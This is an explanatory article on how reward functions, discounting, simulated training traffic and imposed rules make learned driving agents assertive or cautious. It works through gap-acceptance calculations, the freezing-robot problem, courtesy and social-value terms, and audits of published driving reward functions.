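# How training environments and reward design shape the behaviour of learned driving agents

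## How driving systems learn, and what makes driving assertive or cautious

A learned driving agent is a computer program that learns to steer, accelerate and brake from experience or examples, instead of following rules that engineers wrote for each situation. Two such agents can both reach their destinations without a crash and still drive very differently. The difference is easiest to see in an unprotected left turn, which, in a country that drives on the right, is a turn across oncoming traffic at a junction with no green arrow to hold that traffic back. The turning driver typically lacks the right of way, and *Gap acceptance for vehicles turning left across on-coming traffic* describes the task as finding an adequate opening.

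Suppose oncoming cars leave successive gaps of 3, 5, 4, 6, 3 and 9 seconds. A driver who accepts any gap above 4.5 seconds takes the second one, after waiting 3 seconds. A driver who needs at least 8 seconds takes the sixth, after waiting 21 seconds. Assertive driving means accepting smaller gaps, yielding less often and waiting less, as the first driver does. Cautious driving means the opposite. Both drivers in this example get across without trouble.

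Human drivers cover most of that range. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) cites a Californian study of 1,573 observations in which the 15th percentile of accepted gaps was 4.1 seconds, the median 6 and the 80th percentile 8.6. With oncoming cars at 50 km/h, those gaps are about 57, 83 and 119 metres. Engineers plan with a critical gap, roughly the gap at which a driver is as likely to go as to wait. According to a study from the US National Academies, the Highway Capacity Manual puts it at 4.5 seconds for signalised junctions that permit such turns, while the design guide of the American state highway officials recommends 5.5 seconds on an undivided two-lane road and half a second more for each additional lane. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) report that drivers took shorter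 gaps and moved more aggressively in heavier traffic.

Driving programs also differ in how assertive or cautious they are. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) describes simulated left turns across dense traffic. One planner tested whether the oncoming car would give way and then turned, a second ended in deadlock, and a third waited unnecessarily for the approaching car to pass. The first planner had no collisions and one deadlock in 20 runs, which is too few to say much about its safety.

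### Policy, reward and return

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. The policy is the function that turns what the vehicle observes into steering and acceleration. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, define it as a mapping from each state to the probabilities of the possible actions. At each step, often a tenth of a second, the reward function gives the learner a number; driving rewards typically pay for progress and charge for collisions, discomfort and straying from the lane. The return is the sum of these numbers over one drive, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Most methods discount later rewards:

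$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, each $r$ is the reward at one step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Lower values make the policy favour immediate rewards more strongly over later ones.

Discounting alone can make a driving agent less willing to wait. If the agent takes ten steps a second, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for entering the junction, that reward is worth 0.74 at the start if it enters after 3 seconds, but only 0.12 if it enters after 21. The earlier gap therefore gives a higher expected return, even though the reward function has no term for impatience, unless the risk of a collision there is high enough to outweigh the difference.

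Training begins with a policy that acts more or less at random. The program runs many drives and raises the probability of actions that led to higher returns. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, surveyed around 100 papers that use the simulator CARLA and found that more than 80% rely on "model-free" methods, which learn directly from experience without modelling how the surroundings respond. A common one, proximal policy optimisation, limits how far a single update can shift the policy. The reward is the only standard of good driving in this process. Zhu and Zhao found that rewards and inputs are designed largely by trial and adjustment, and warned that changing a design or tuning its parameters could produce a substantially different policy.

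### Why the learning happens in simulation

Learning by trial and error on public roads would be dangerous and very slow. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that its agents crash frequently at the start of training. Once a driver is competent, crashes are too rare for it to learn much from them. The same paper cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and as many as one per 24,800 km in harder places such as San Francisco. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two policies for possible use in the Estonian city of Tartu. One learned from 57 years of simulated driving and the other from 630, each within 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor.

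A simulator has to supply everything the road would, starting with a map. Sisask and colleagues used 436 km of real lanes in Tartu. The nuPlan simulator, built on more than 1,300 hours of recorded driving, provides a route, the drivable area and speed limits, and represents other road users as boxes with a position and a velocity (*Closing the Loop*, 2025). CARLA can also generate camera, lidar and radar data under changing weather. Large training runs often omit sensor data for speed and give the policy exact positions instead. Sisask and colleagues did this and list it as a limitation, since real sensors miss what is behind a wall and make errors about the rest. A policy that always has the exact speed of an oncoming car may learn to take gaps that would be reckless with a poorer estimate, so the simulation should include sensor errors too.

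How an episode ends affects what a driving agent learns. In the Tartu simulator, episodes last 20, 30 or 40 seconds, and a learned estimate replaces the rewards that would have come after the cut-off. Without that estimate, a policy that waits 21 seconds to turn would get no reward for the turn in a 20-second episode. For agents with a large enough collision penalty, a collision ends the drive, so they lose all later rewards in addition to receiving the penalty.

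The remaining ingredient is other traffic. *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses three sorts of simulated road user: replayed recordings, cars that follow a formula, and models trained on human driving. A replayed car keeps to its recorded path even if the learner is now standing in it. The usual formula is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced to study motorway congestion. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car ahead and the speed $\Delta v$ at which it is closing that gap:

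$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The first two terms in the bracket bring the car up to its desired speed $v_0$. The third brakes it when the actual gap falls towards or below the desired gap $s^*$, which is the sum of a standstill distance $s_0$, the distance covered in the time headway $T$, and an allowance for closing speed. The maximum acceleration is $a$, and $b$ is a comfortable rate of braking. With common values ($s_0$ = 2 m, $T$ = 1.5 s, $a$ = 0.73 m/s² and $b$ = 1.67 m/s²), the desired gap is 23 metres when both cars are travelling at 14 m/s. If the car ahead is 5 m/s slower, the desired gap grows to about 55 metres.

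This keeps following orderly, and Treiber and colleagues show that the braking term prevents collisions in a single lane. The formula has no term for a car that waits to cross. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared IDM traffic with recordings and with a learned traffic model. The IDM cars kept longer times to collision than real drivers do, stayed in the centre of their lanes and, in a junction scene, took the right of way every time. They seldom hit one another, but the rate of collisions with the car under test was 2.33%, against 1.45% with the learned traffic. A policy that trains among such cars encounters traffic that follows cautiously but does not give way at a junction, a combination that would be unusual in a human driver.

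### Imitation and self-play

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving, which avoids both the crashes and the need to write a reward function. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, minimises the squared difference between the policy's action and the driver's action in the same situation. Small errors then carry the car into situations that the recordings do not cover, where its errors grow. DAgger addresses this by letting the learner drive, collecting the expert's action for the states it reaches, and adding these examples to the training data. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function under which the recorded driving would have been optimal. An imitator's driving style should depend heavily on whose driving its developers recorded, and in what traffic.

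Self-play keeps the reward but replaces the scripted traffic with copies of the policy. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* describes one shared policy that drives up to 64 vehicles in a scene. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it, and the interactions become harder without anyone designing them. *TerraZero* (2026) calls this effect an automatic curriculum. Gigaflow, a self-play system from 2025, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road.

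A policy that drives well among copies of itself will not necessarily drive well among people, though. Self-play has succeeded mostly in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, while drivers mostly share an interest in getting past each other. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to real-world use, because a policy that maximises reward may be unpredictable to people and fail to coordinate with them. In the Tartu experiments, Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road behind a stop line, which on their map also stands for a yield sign. None led to a collision, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who yielded in only one encounter. The copies were following a convention that had almost nothing to do with the legal right of way, and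 a human driver on the main road would not have known about it.

### Measuring driving style

Researchers describe style and its consequences with a handful of measures.

| Measure | What it records | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted gap | Time between two vehicles in the stream that the driver enters or crosses | Shorter is more assertive |
| Headway | Time a following car needs to cover the distance to the car ahead | Shorter is more assertive |
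| Time to collision | Distance to another road user divided by closing speed | Shorter means less margin |
| Yield rate | Share of encounters in which the vehicle lets the other go first | Lower is more assertive |
| Waiting time | Delay before the vehicle enters or crosses | Shorter is more assertive |
| Goal completion | Share of drives that reach the destination | Low values can come from timidity, deadlock, crashes or wrong turns |
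| At-fault collision rate | Collisions attributed to the vehicle under test, per drive or per distance | A measure of safety, not of style |

None of these measures is as objective as it looks. When a pedestrian walked over a crosswalk in the Tartu tests, the policy stopped in front of the crosswalk in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count the first two outcomes as yielding, which gives 85%, but counting only full stops would give 14%. Goal completion can also mislead, because a bold manoeuvre that fails can look like timidity in the statistics. On CARLA routes, some of their drives failed because the policy pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car, and both cars braked and stayed put.

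Deciding who is at fault in a collision also takes judgement. Of 15 collisions between the Transformer-based policy and other vehicles, three were rear-end impacts by another car, one came from a car driving into oncoming traffic, and one existed before the route began. Five were side-swipes, three happened in the oncoming lane while passing, and two followed a failure to yield at a four-way stop. Even a car hit from behind may be partly at fault if it braked for no reason.

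Assertive driving is distinct from both unlawful and unsafe driving. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, separate safety from compliance, and within compliance they distinguish traffic law from norms such as courtesy and predictability. Stop signs show why separating safety from compliance is useful. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 violations of a benchmark's stop-sign rule by a policy that had no reward for stopping at the sign. In 62% of them, the policy had no other vehicle to interact with, and in another 24% it stopped to yield, but before or after the sign. Only the remaining 14%, in which it failed to stop and created danger, were plainly unsafe.

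Caution does not guarantee safety either. The same policy sometimes stopped in the middle of a tight turn that it had room to complete, which on a real street would endanger the traffic behind it. No fixed number of seconds separates a safe gap from an unsafe one. In the 2019 left-turn simulation, the automated car collided whenever it took a gap under 5 seconds, although many of the Californian drivers had accepted shorter gaps. Shinde and colleagues would require a longer gap in poor visibility.

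### Reward, training traffic and imposed rules

Whether a learned driver waits for the 8-second gap or takes the 4.5-second gap can depend on its reward, its training traffic and any rules imposed on it. The reward sets how heavily a delay is penalised relative to a collision. The training traffic determines what happens when the policy pushes in. If simulated cars always brake, pushing in is rewarded, and if they never do, the policy learns to wait or to crash. Engineers can also enforce a rule that stops the car from taking a gap below a set limit, whatever the reward. For example, Shinde and colleagues specify that an automated vehicle may begin the left turn only if the signal permits it, the oncoming car is further away than a set time to collision, and no pedestrian or cyclist is in the conflicting crosswalk.

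The influences are hard to separate using results alone. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy trained among recorded and IDM vehicles with one that also had up to ten copies of itself in the traffic. Their mean scores on six simulated evaluations were comparable. The two policies may still accept different gaps, since policies with different driving styles can have similar overall scores.

A researcher with a simulator can find out what makes a driving system assertive or cautious by changing one influence and holding the others fixed, but the answer then applies to artificial traffic. Systems that drive in real traffic are mostly trained in secret. People in a city where Waymo operates robotaxis could notice them becoming more assertive but be unable to tell whether a new reward, different training traffic or a looser rule was responsible. Theory and published reward functions help narrow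 down the possible causes, and trials with people test whether a style learned in simulation carries over to driving among humans. Official records document cases that went wrong, but they seldom include the number of uneventful turns needed to calculate a rate.

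## What theory predicts about risk, waiting and negotiation

A car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, and the next gap is a tight one. Its reward function pays $R$ for getting across, charges $C$ for a collision and charges $c$ for every second of waiting. In this gap the car would collide with probability $p$, while a safe gap will come after $T$ seconds. Leaving out discounting for the moment, the expected returns are

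$$\text{go: } (1-p)R - pC \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } R - cT$$

Going has the higher return when

$$p < \frac{cT}{R+C}$$

The right-hand side is the highest risk of collision worth taking under this reward. The numerator is the reward the agent loses by waiting. The denominator is the reward it loses by colliding, which includes both the penalty and the missed reward for crossing.

With $R$ = 1, $C$ = 1, $c$ = 0.01 and $T$ = 10, the threshold is 5%. The table shows the threshold for different penalties and waits. Its last column converts each threshold to a gap length, assuming that a 3-second gap carries a 20% risk and that each additional 1.5 seconds divides the risk by ten. The figures in this assumption are invented.

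| Collision cost $C$ | Wait for a safe gap $T$ | Highest risk worth taking | Shortest gap worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 5% | 3.9 s |
| 1 | 60 s | 30% | 2.7 s |
| 100 | 10 s | 0.1% | 6.5 s |
| 100 | 60 s | 0.6% | 5.3 s |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cuts the risk the car will accept by a factor of about fifty. Lengthening the wait from 10 seconds to 60 multiplies that risk by six, whatever the penalty. The same reward therefore leads the car to take more risk in denser traffic, where safe gaps take longer to come. The National Academies reported a shift in the same direction among human drivers.

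Discounting can have a larger effect than the explicit charge for waiting. Without that charge, and with the earlier discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, the threshold for a ten-second wait is 32% with $C$ = 1 and 0.6% with $C$ = 100. Both are about six times the corresponding thresholds under the charge of 0.01 per second.

The derivation also assumes that waiting is safe. If the car has a risk $w$ of a collision while it waits, such as being hit from behind, the threshold rises by $w$. This matters because in some simulated traffic a cautious policy collides more often than a normal one.

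### When no safe gap comes

More generally, if $V$ is the expected return from waiting, the car should go when $p < (R-V)/(R+C)$. If a safe gap comes after $T$ seconds, $V = R - cT$, which gives the earlier threshold. If no safe gap comes before the drive ends in $H$ seconds, $V = -cH$.

If $C$ = 100 and 30 seconds are left, with the other values as before, the threshold is 1.3%. If every gap carries a 2% risk, going has an expected return of −1.02 and staying put has a return of −0.3, so the best policy is to wait at the junction until time runs out. Better training would therefore not get the car moving, but a lower penalty or a longer episode could. With two minutes left, staying put has a return of −1.2, so the car goes.

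*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described a closely related outcome, the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot in a crowd stops because its planner classes every path forward as unsafe. Poor prediction is an obvious possible cause, because a planner that is unsure where people will walk has to keep clear of everywhere they might, which soon leaves it no room to move.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that better prediction cannot solve the problem. If the planner knew everyone's future path exactly, the quality of the robot's best route would depend only on the free space between those paths. As more people entered a fixed area, that space would shrink and the best route would get worse. Uncertainty about the paths could only make it worse still. The problem is also common with only a few people. When they walk towards the robot shoulder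 to shoulder, it has to go all the way round them, even if they would have let it through.

The fault is assuming that people will walk the same paths whatever the robot does. Pedestrians get through crowds because they make room for one another, so Trautman proposed predicting the robot's path and the people's paths jointly. He warned against the simpler approach of assuming that everyone will give way to the robot, which he expected to make it overaggressive and potentially dangerous.

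Trautman tested a planner that models cooperation on a wheeled robot in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. According to the counts reproduced in Trautman and Patel's *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, a planner with no model of cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the cooperative planner. The difference also appears among runs of similar crowd density, so easier crowds don't explain it. It disappeared in the densest crowds, where the cooperative planner was unsafe in all five of its runs.

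The trial suggests that a robot that expects no cooperation is both slower and less safe, because it swerves to avoid people who would have stepped aside. It is unclear how far this applies to cars, since drivers can use lanes and rights of way to coordinate, and a wrong guess about whether someone will yield does more harm at 50 km/h than at walking pace.

Learning alone does not remove the problem. Trautman and Patel also describe simulated tests of two planners that their developers had trained by reinforcement learning. One froze, and the other kept moving but collided too often to be deployed. Trautman and Patel thought a different reward function or training regimen might make the second planner acceptably safe.

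### The penalty for rare accidents

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) argues that, in practice, engineers cannot rule out accidents simply by setting a high enough penalty for them. Let $P$ be the probability that a drive ends in an accident, let $C$ be the penalty for an accident, and let the return of every other drive lie between −1 and 1. Accidents then lower the expected return by $PC$. If $PC$ is negligible, the learner can gain by driving recklessly, because a few more completed overtakes outweigh the accidents. To hold the probability of an accident to $P$, the penalty must therefore be much larger than $1/P$, which is well above a billion for a target of one accident in a billion drives.

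Such a penalty makes the learning signal very noisy. The variance of the return is roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}[G] \approx PC^2$$

With $P$ at one in a billion and $C$ at only a billion, the standard deviation is about 32,000, while the returns of ordinary drives differ by at most 2. If the program updates its policy after every million drives, 999 batches out of 1,000 contain no accident, and the penalty has no effect on them. In the remaining batch, the penalty for a single accident outweighs everything else the program could have learned. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a learner needs about $1/P$ drives on average to see even one accident, and that the usual method of subtracting a baseline from the return only moves the noise into the baseline.

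The argument that the crash penalty must be large is strong. Under the gap rule with $C$ = 100 and a 10-second wait, a gap with a 0.05% risk is worth taking, and a car that took one such gap on every drive would crash about once in 2,000 drives. But the penalty needed depends on how much the car gains by taking the risk, and the argument is based on a gain of around 1. If a risky move reduces the car's waiting penalty by only 0.001, a crash penalty of a million is enough to deter a one-in-a-billion risk, so an engineer can get part of the effect of a larger crash penalty by penalising delay less.

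The noise calculation makes narrower assumptions, that accidents occur at their natural rate and give no signal until they happen. A simulator can start thousands of drives a few seconds before a conflict, which makes collisions common in the training data. The reward can also penalise near misses, which are far more frequent than crashes, although this may make the policy wait for longer gaps. And a policy learns to avoid the most common kinds of collision early in training, long before rarity becomes a problem. At 10 km a drive, Gigaflow's reported distance between failures is equivalent to one failure in 300,000 drives. This suggests how far learning from a reward can go, but it is still a long way from one in a billion. These measures work only for dangers that the simulator contains. If children never run out from behind parked vans in training, penalties won't teach the car to slow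 down near parked vans.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard limits belong outside the learned policy. In their design, the policy chooses a target speed, a position in the lane and, for each nearby vehicle, whether to give way or go first. A conventional planner then finds a path that follows these choices as closely as the hard limits allow. They demonstrated the design on a double merge, where cars from two sides have to swap sides within a short stretch of road. They used proprietary software and described the result as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) later set out limits of this kind under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

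The split also lets engineers reward progress more freely, because the limits prevent the worst outcomes. Within those limits, the learned policy can drive quite assertively. One option in the double merge, called "push", is to move onto the lane marking and wait there for an opening.

### Nudging other drivers

Pushing into a gap works because the risk depends partly on how the other driver responds. Suppose a left turn ends in a collision half the time if the oncoming driver does not brake, and never if the driver does. A planner that treats the oncoming car as a moving obstacle that will not react calculates a 50% risk and waits. A planner that assigns a 95% probability to braking calculates a 2.5% risk, which is below the 5% threshold, and goes. If only 80% of drivers actually brake, the risk is 10% and the car should have waited. A policy trained among cars that always brake can make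 this mistake even if its reward function has no fault.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, turned the dependence into a method of planning. They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward function $R_H$ for human drivers. The car then chooses its own actions $u_R$ in the expectation that the human will respond with whatever actions $u_H$ are best under $R_H$:

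$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(x,u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^* = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x,u_R,u_H)$$

Here $x$ is the current situation and $R_R$ is the car's own reward. The planner of Sadigh and colleagues merged ahead of another car, relying on the other driver to brake, whereas a planner without this model merged behind. Their planner also blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that a person would go first. These manoeuvres came out of the optimisation without being programmed, and the user study suggested that people responded as intended.

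A car can also use small movements to learn about another driver. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) added manoeuvres that probe a driver's style or attention, such as inching forward at an intersection to see whether the car can go. In the example above, if the driver brakes in response, the probability rises from 80 or 95 in 100 to near certainty. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later account of this work, describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer.

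These calculations are weakest in their model of the human driver, which assumes that the car moves first and the human then chooses the best response. Real drivers may refuse to yield on principle, fail to notice the car's move, or learn after a few encounters that this kind of car backs off when challenged.

### Exploiting a car that always yields

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, considered people who do learn this. He treated an unsignalled crosswalk as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but both lose badly if neither gives way. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, the pedestrian in his model yields to a human driver but walks out in front of a self-driving car, knowing that the car will obey the law and will not be drunk or distracted.

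The gap rule gives the same result from the pedestrian's side. Someone who will accept a risk of one in 1,000 to save ten seconds stays on the kerb if one driver in 200 fails to stop. If the car always stops, the risk is zero and there is no reason to wait. On a busy street one pedestrian follows another, and the car hardly moves. Millard-Ball therefore expected self-driving cars to be at a disadvantage in city traffic and pedestrians to benefit.

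Millard-Ball's pedestrian and Sadigh's merging car both gain by committing first, against an opponent who can be relied on to react. At a real crosswalk, whoever can make that commitment believable wins, and if the car has a strict rule to yield, that is the pedestrian. A car without such a rule might not keep yielding. If its developers retrained it among pedestrians who exploit it, $T$ would grow and the reward would favour more risk, until people could no longer be sure that the car would stop. Millard-Ball's prediction therefore applies best to cars with an imposed rule or a very large penalty for hitting anyone.

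The prediction also requires people to recognise the cars. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reported that Millard-Ball expected the cars to be introduced gradually. During that period, pedestrians could not tell whether a person or a computer was driving, and might wait to be sure that the car had seen them. Conspicuous roof sensors make a robotaxi easier to recognise, which gives pedestrians less reason to wait.

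The model was theoretical, and Millard-Ball had not tested it on a street. Trautman's dining-hall robot provides a little support for it. According to Caltech, people mostly ignored the robot while it moved with purpose, but once it paused they began to harass it, and sometimes it could not get going again. How people treat a slow robot in a cafeteria is weak evidence about how they cross a road. However, the observation suggests that a pause can itself make the next opening less likely, an effect that a fixed penalty for waiting leaves out.

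### Courtesy and social value orientation

Cars that profit by nudging people prompted a different reply. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that planners had gone from too conservative to too aggressive as they became better at anticipating reactions. Earlier cars could afford a selfish objective because they kept out of everyone's way. The newer ones cut people off. Sun and colleagues therefore added a courtesy term to the cost that the car minimises:

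$$C_{\text{car}} = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda \max\big(0,\; C_{\text{human}} - C_{\text{alt}}\big)$$

$C_{\text{human}}$ is the other driver's cost given what the car does, $C_{\text{alt}}$ is what that cost would have been in a reference case, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of courtesy. The car is penalised for leaving the other driver worse off than in the reference case, but gets no reward for leaving them better off.

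In simulation, a selfish car turned left at once and forced the oncoming driver to brake, while a courteous one waited in the middle of the intersection until the driver had passed. In merges, a car with a larger $\lambda$ left a larger gap in front of the human driver or pulled in behind. The planner looked only one second ahead, and the "human" in these scenes was another optimising program. Sun and colleagues also tested the idea on recorded motorway driving. A model with the courtesy term matched the real trajectories more closely than one without it, which suggests that some courtesy is part of how people drive.

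What counts as courteous depends on the comparison. In one simulated scene, a human driver wants to turn right into the path of a robot car coming from the left. If the comparison is with an empty road, or with a robot car devoted to helping, the robot car slows and lets the human go first. If the comparison is with a robot car that carries on as before, the robot car goes first, because the human would have had to wait anyway. The formula doesn't determine which comparison is fair, so engineers have to choose, much as traffic law does when it assigns the right of way.

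The gap rule shows how much restraint a courtesy term buys. If going now costs the oncoming driver $d$ seconds, and the car counts each of them at $\lambda$ times its own waiting charge, the threshold becomes

$$p < \frac{cT - \lambda cd}{R+C}$$

In the first example, if taking the gap delays the other driver by 4 seconds and $\lambda$ = 1, the threshold falls from 5% to 3%. At $\lambda$ = 2.5, the car will not take the gap however small the risk. When the wait for a safe gap is 60 seconds, the same 4-second delay at $\lambda$ = 1 lowers the threshold only from 30% to 28%. A fixed $\lambda$ therefore restrains the car least in dense traffic, where the reward leads it to accept the most risk, unless the calculation also includes the delay to drivers further back.

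Social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much a person values others' welfare relative to their own, offers a more general weighting. *RACE-SM* (2024), which uses it in a reward for motorway merging, traces it to a ring model by Griesinger and colleagues, in which an angle represents the preference. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) gives the usual formula:

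$$U_{\text{total}} = \cos(\varphi)\,U_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\,U_{\text{other}}$$

At 0° the car considers only itself, at 45° it weighs both sides equally, and at 90° it considers only the other. For delays, the angle sets the weight on the other driver's time, as $\lambda$ does. At 20°, a second of another driver's delay counts as much as 0.36 seconds of the car's own. Unlike the courtesy term, this formula also rewards the car for making others better off.

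*Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) holds that the best angle for traffic as a whole lies somewhere between the two extremes. At 90° the car gives no weight to its own progress and may let others pass indefinitely, so the frozen robot problem returns. The angle can also describe people, and *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) reports that adding it to a game-theoretic model of drivers significantly improves predictions of their trajectories. A car could in principle estimate how selfish an approaching driver is before relying on that driver to brake.

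Neither device solves the problem Millard-Ball raised. Pedestrians can still take advantage of a courteous car, and the more weight it gives to their convenience, the less they risk by stepping out in front of it.

### The risk estimates inside a trained network

All these results describe the best policy for a car that is given $p$ and $T$. A trained network has no explicit values for them that an engineer could read, and any estimate of risk it has is spread across its weights.

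This makes it hard to tell why a car drives boldly. Suppose a car takes a gap with a true collision risk of 2%. Perhaps its reward makes any risk below 5% worth taking, and it estimated this one correctly. Or perhaps its reward sets the limit at 0.1%, and it estimated the risk at 0.05%. The driving looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A higher collision penalty would restrain a car that estimated the risk correctly, but one that underestimated it needs better sensors or training data in which such gaps lead to collisions.

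Such estimates deserve the least trust when events are rare. *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty*, a Caltech thesis, found that widely used models of uncertainty can be highly inaccurate when they predict rare events. Even estimates that are right on average can lead to bold driving. For example, a car with a risk limit of 5% might face gaps that each carry a risk of 8%, with each estimate equally likely to be 4% or 12%. The car goes at the first estimate of 4%, and the chance that it has gone by the third gap is seven in eight. Because it goes only when its estimate is too low, it always takes more risk than it estimated.

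The policy must also estimate the wait, because a driver at a junction cannot know when the next safe gap will come. Its expectations can only come from the traffic it trained on. Engineers can test for the trade-off by giving the policy identical gaps in light and heavy simulated traffic. If heavier traffic does not make it accept shorter gaps, the rule derived above is a poor description of what it learned.

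## Audits of published reward functions

A trained network's estimates of risk are hidden, but the reward it learned from is a short formula that researchers often publish. When they do, anyone can calculate which of two drives earns the higher return without training a policy.

Most published reward functions combine the same few terms. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts these into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, which penalises a scrape in a car park as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers therefore scale the penalty by the kind of road user involved or by the car's speed. Neither the fixed nor the scaled penalty distinguishes a near miss from passing at a safe distance, so others also penalise the car whenever its time to collision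 falls below a threshold. At a junction, this penalises the car for taking a tight gap even if it gets through.

Progress terms encourage a car to accept smaller gaps. They may reward reaching the destination, distance travelled or speed, or penalise every time step. Another common design penalises any deviation from a target speed. Abouelazm and colleagues found that this target is often fixed, typically at the speed limit, whatever the traffic or weather. A car that correctly stops to wait for a turn then receives the full penalty at every step.

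Comfort terms penalise hard acceleration, jerk and sharp steering, but nine of the reviewed papers had none. A penalty for hard braking can also discourage an emergency stop. Traffic-rule terms mostly cover lane keeping and speeding, and only one of the reviewed reward functions rewarded the agent for respecting the right of way.

In the CARLA papers that Delavari and colleagues surveyed, collisions, speed and distance from the lane centre were among the most frequent reward terms. In at least 11 of those papers, the episode also ends if the car stays still for too long, commonly 30 to 60 seconds. The car then loses any rewards it would have earned later. Unless training replaces them with an estimate, this rule penalises long waits even though it isn't in the reward formula.

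The usual way to combine the terms is to add them up, with or without weights:

$$r = w_1 r_{\text{safety}} + w_2 r_{\text{progress}} + w_3 r_{\text{comfort}} + w_4 r_{\text{rules}}$$

When a reward function adds its terms together, enough reward from one term can offset any penalty from another. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from a reward that gives 1 point per step for each metre per second of speed, subtracts 200 for a collision and subtracts 0.1 per step to stop the car standing still. At 8 m/s, the car makes up for the collision penalty in about 25 steps. The paper's full reward also subtracts 200 when the time to collision is short, so driving too close is penalised as heavily as crashing. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses a simple sum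 of terms for progress, speed, lane position and a final reward or penalty.

### The 2021 audit

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), the most thorough audit of published reward functions for driving, reviewed 19 papers that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. Knox and colleagues studied ten in detail and wrote to the authors for details the papers left out. They also proposed eight checks for reward functions. A reward that fails any of the first four has a definite fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

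| Check | What counts as a failure | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged | Separate the shaping from the true reward, use a safe method or remove it |
| 2. Wrong order | A drive that people agree is worse earns a higher return | Match the order to people's judgement |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward makes a higher risk worthwhile than people would accept | Derive the acceptable risk from people |
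| 4. Loopholes | The policy learns bad behaviour because the reward encourages it | Remove the encouragement |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Something that matters, such as comfort, has no term | Add a term |
| 6. Redundant outcomes | Two terms count the same harm | Count it once |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the trained policy performs well | Adjust it only to measure outcomes better, or tune the shaping separately |
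| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits the full reward, discount factor, step length or ending conditions | Publish them all, with reasons |

At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. Some of this shaping relates directly to how assertively a car drives. Li and Czarnecki (2019) penalised the car for delaying at a stop sign when it had the right of way, and Min, Kim and Huh (2019) rewarded it for overtaking. Henaff, LeCun and Canziani (2019) penalised it for getting close to other vehicles.

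Shaping terms like these reward a habit even when it does harm. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used shaping, and none separated it from the true reward or showed that it was harmless. In one, Jaritz and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that their racing car took poor lines because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

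For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They could score nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crashing car the higher return.

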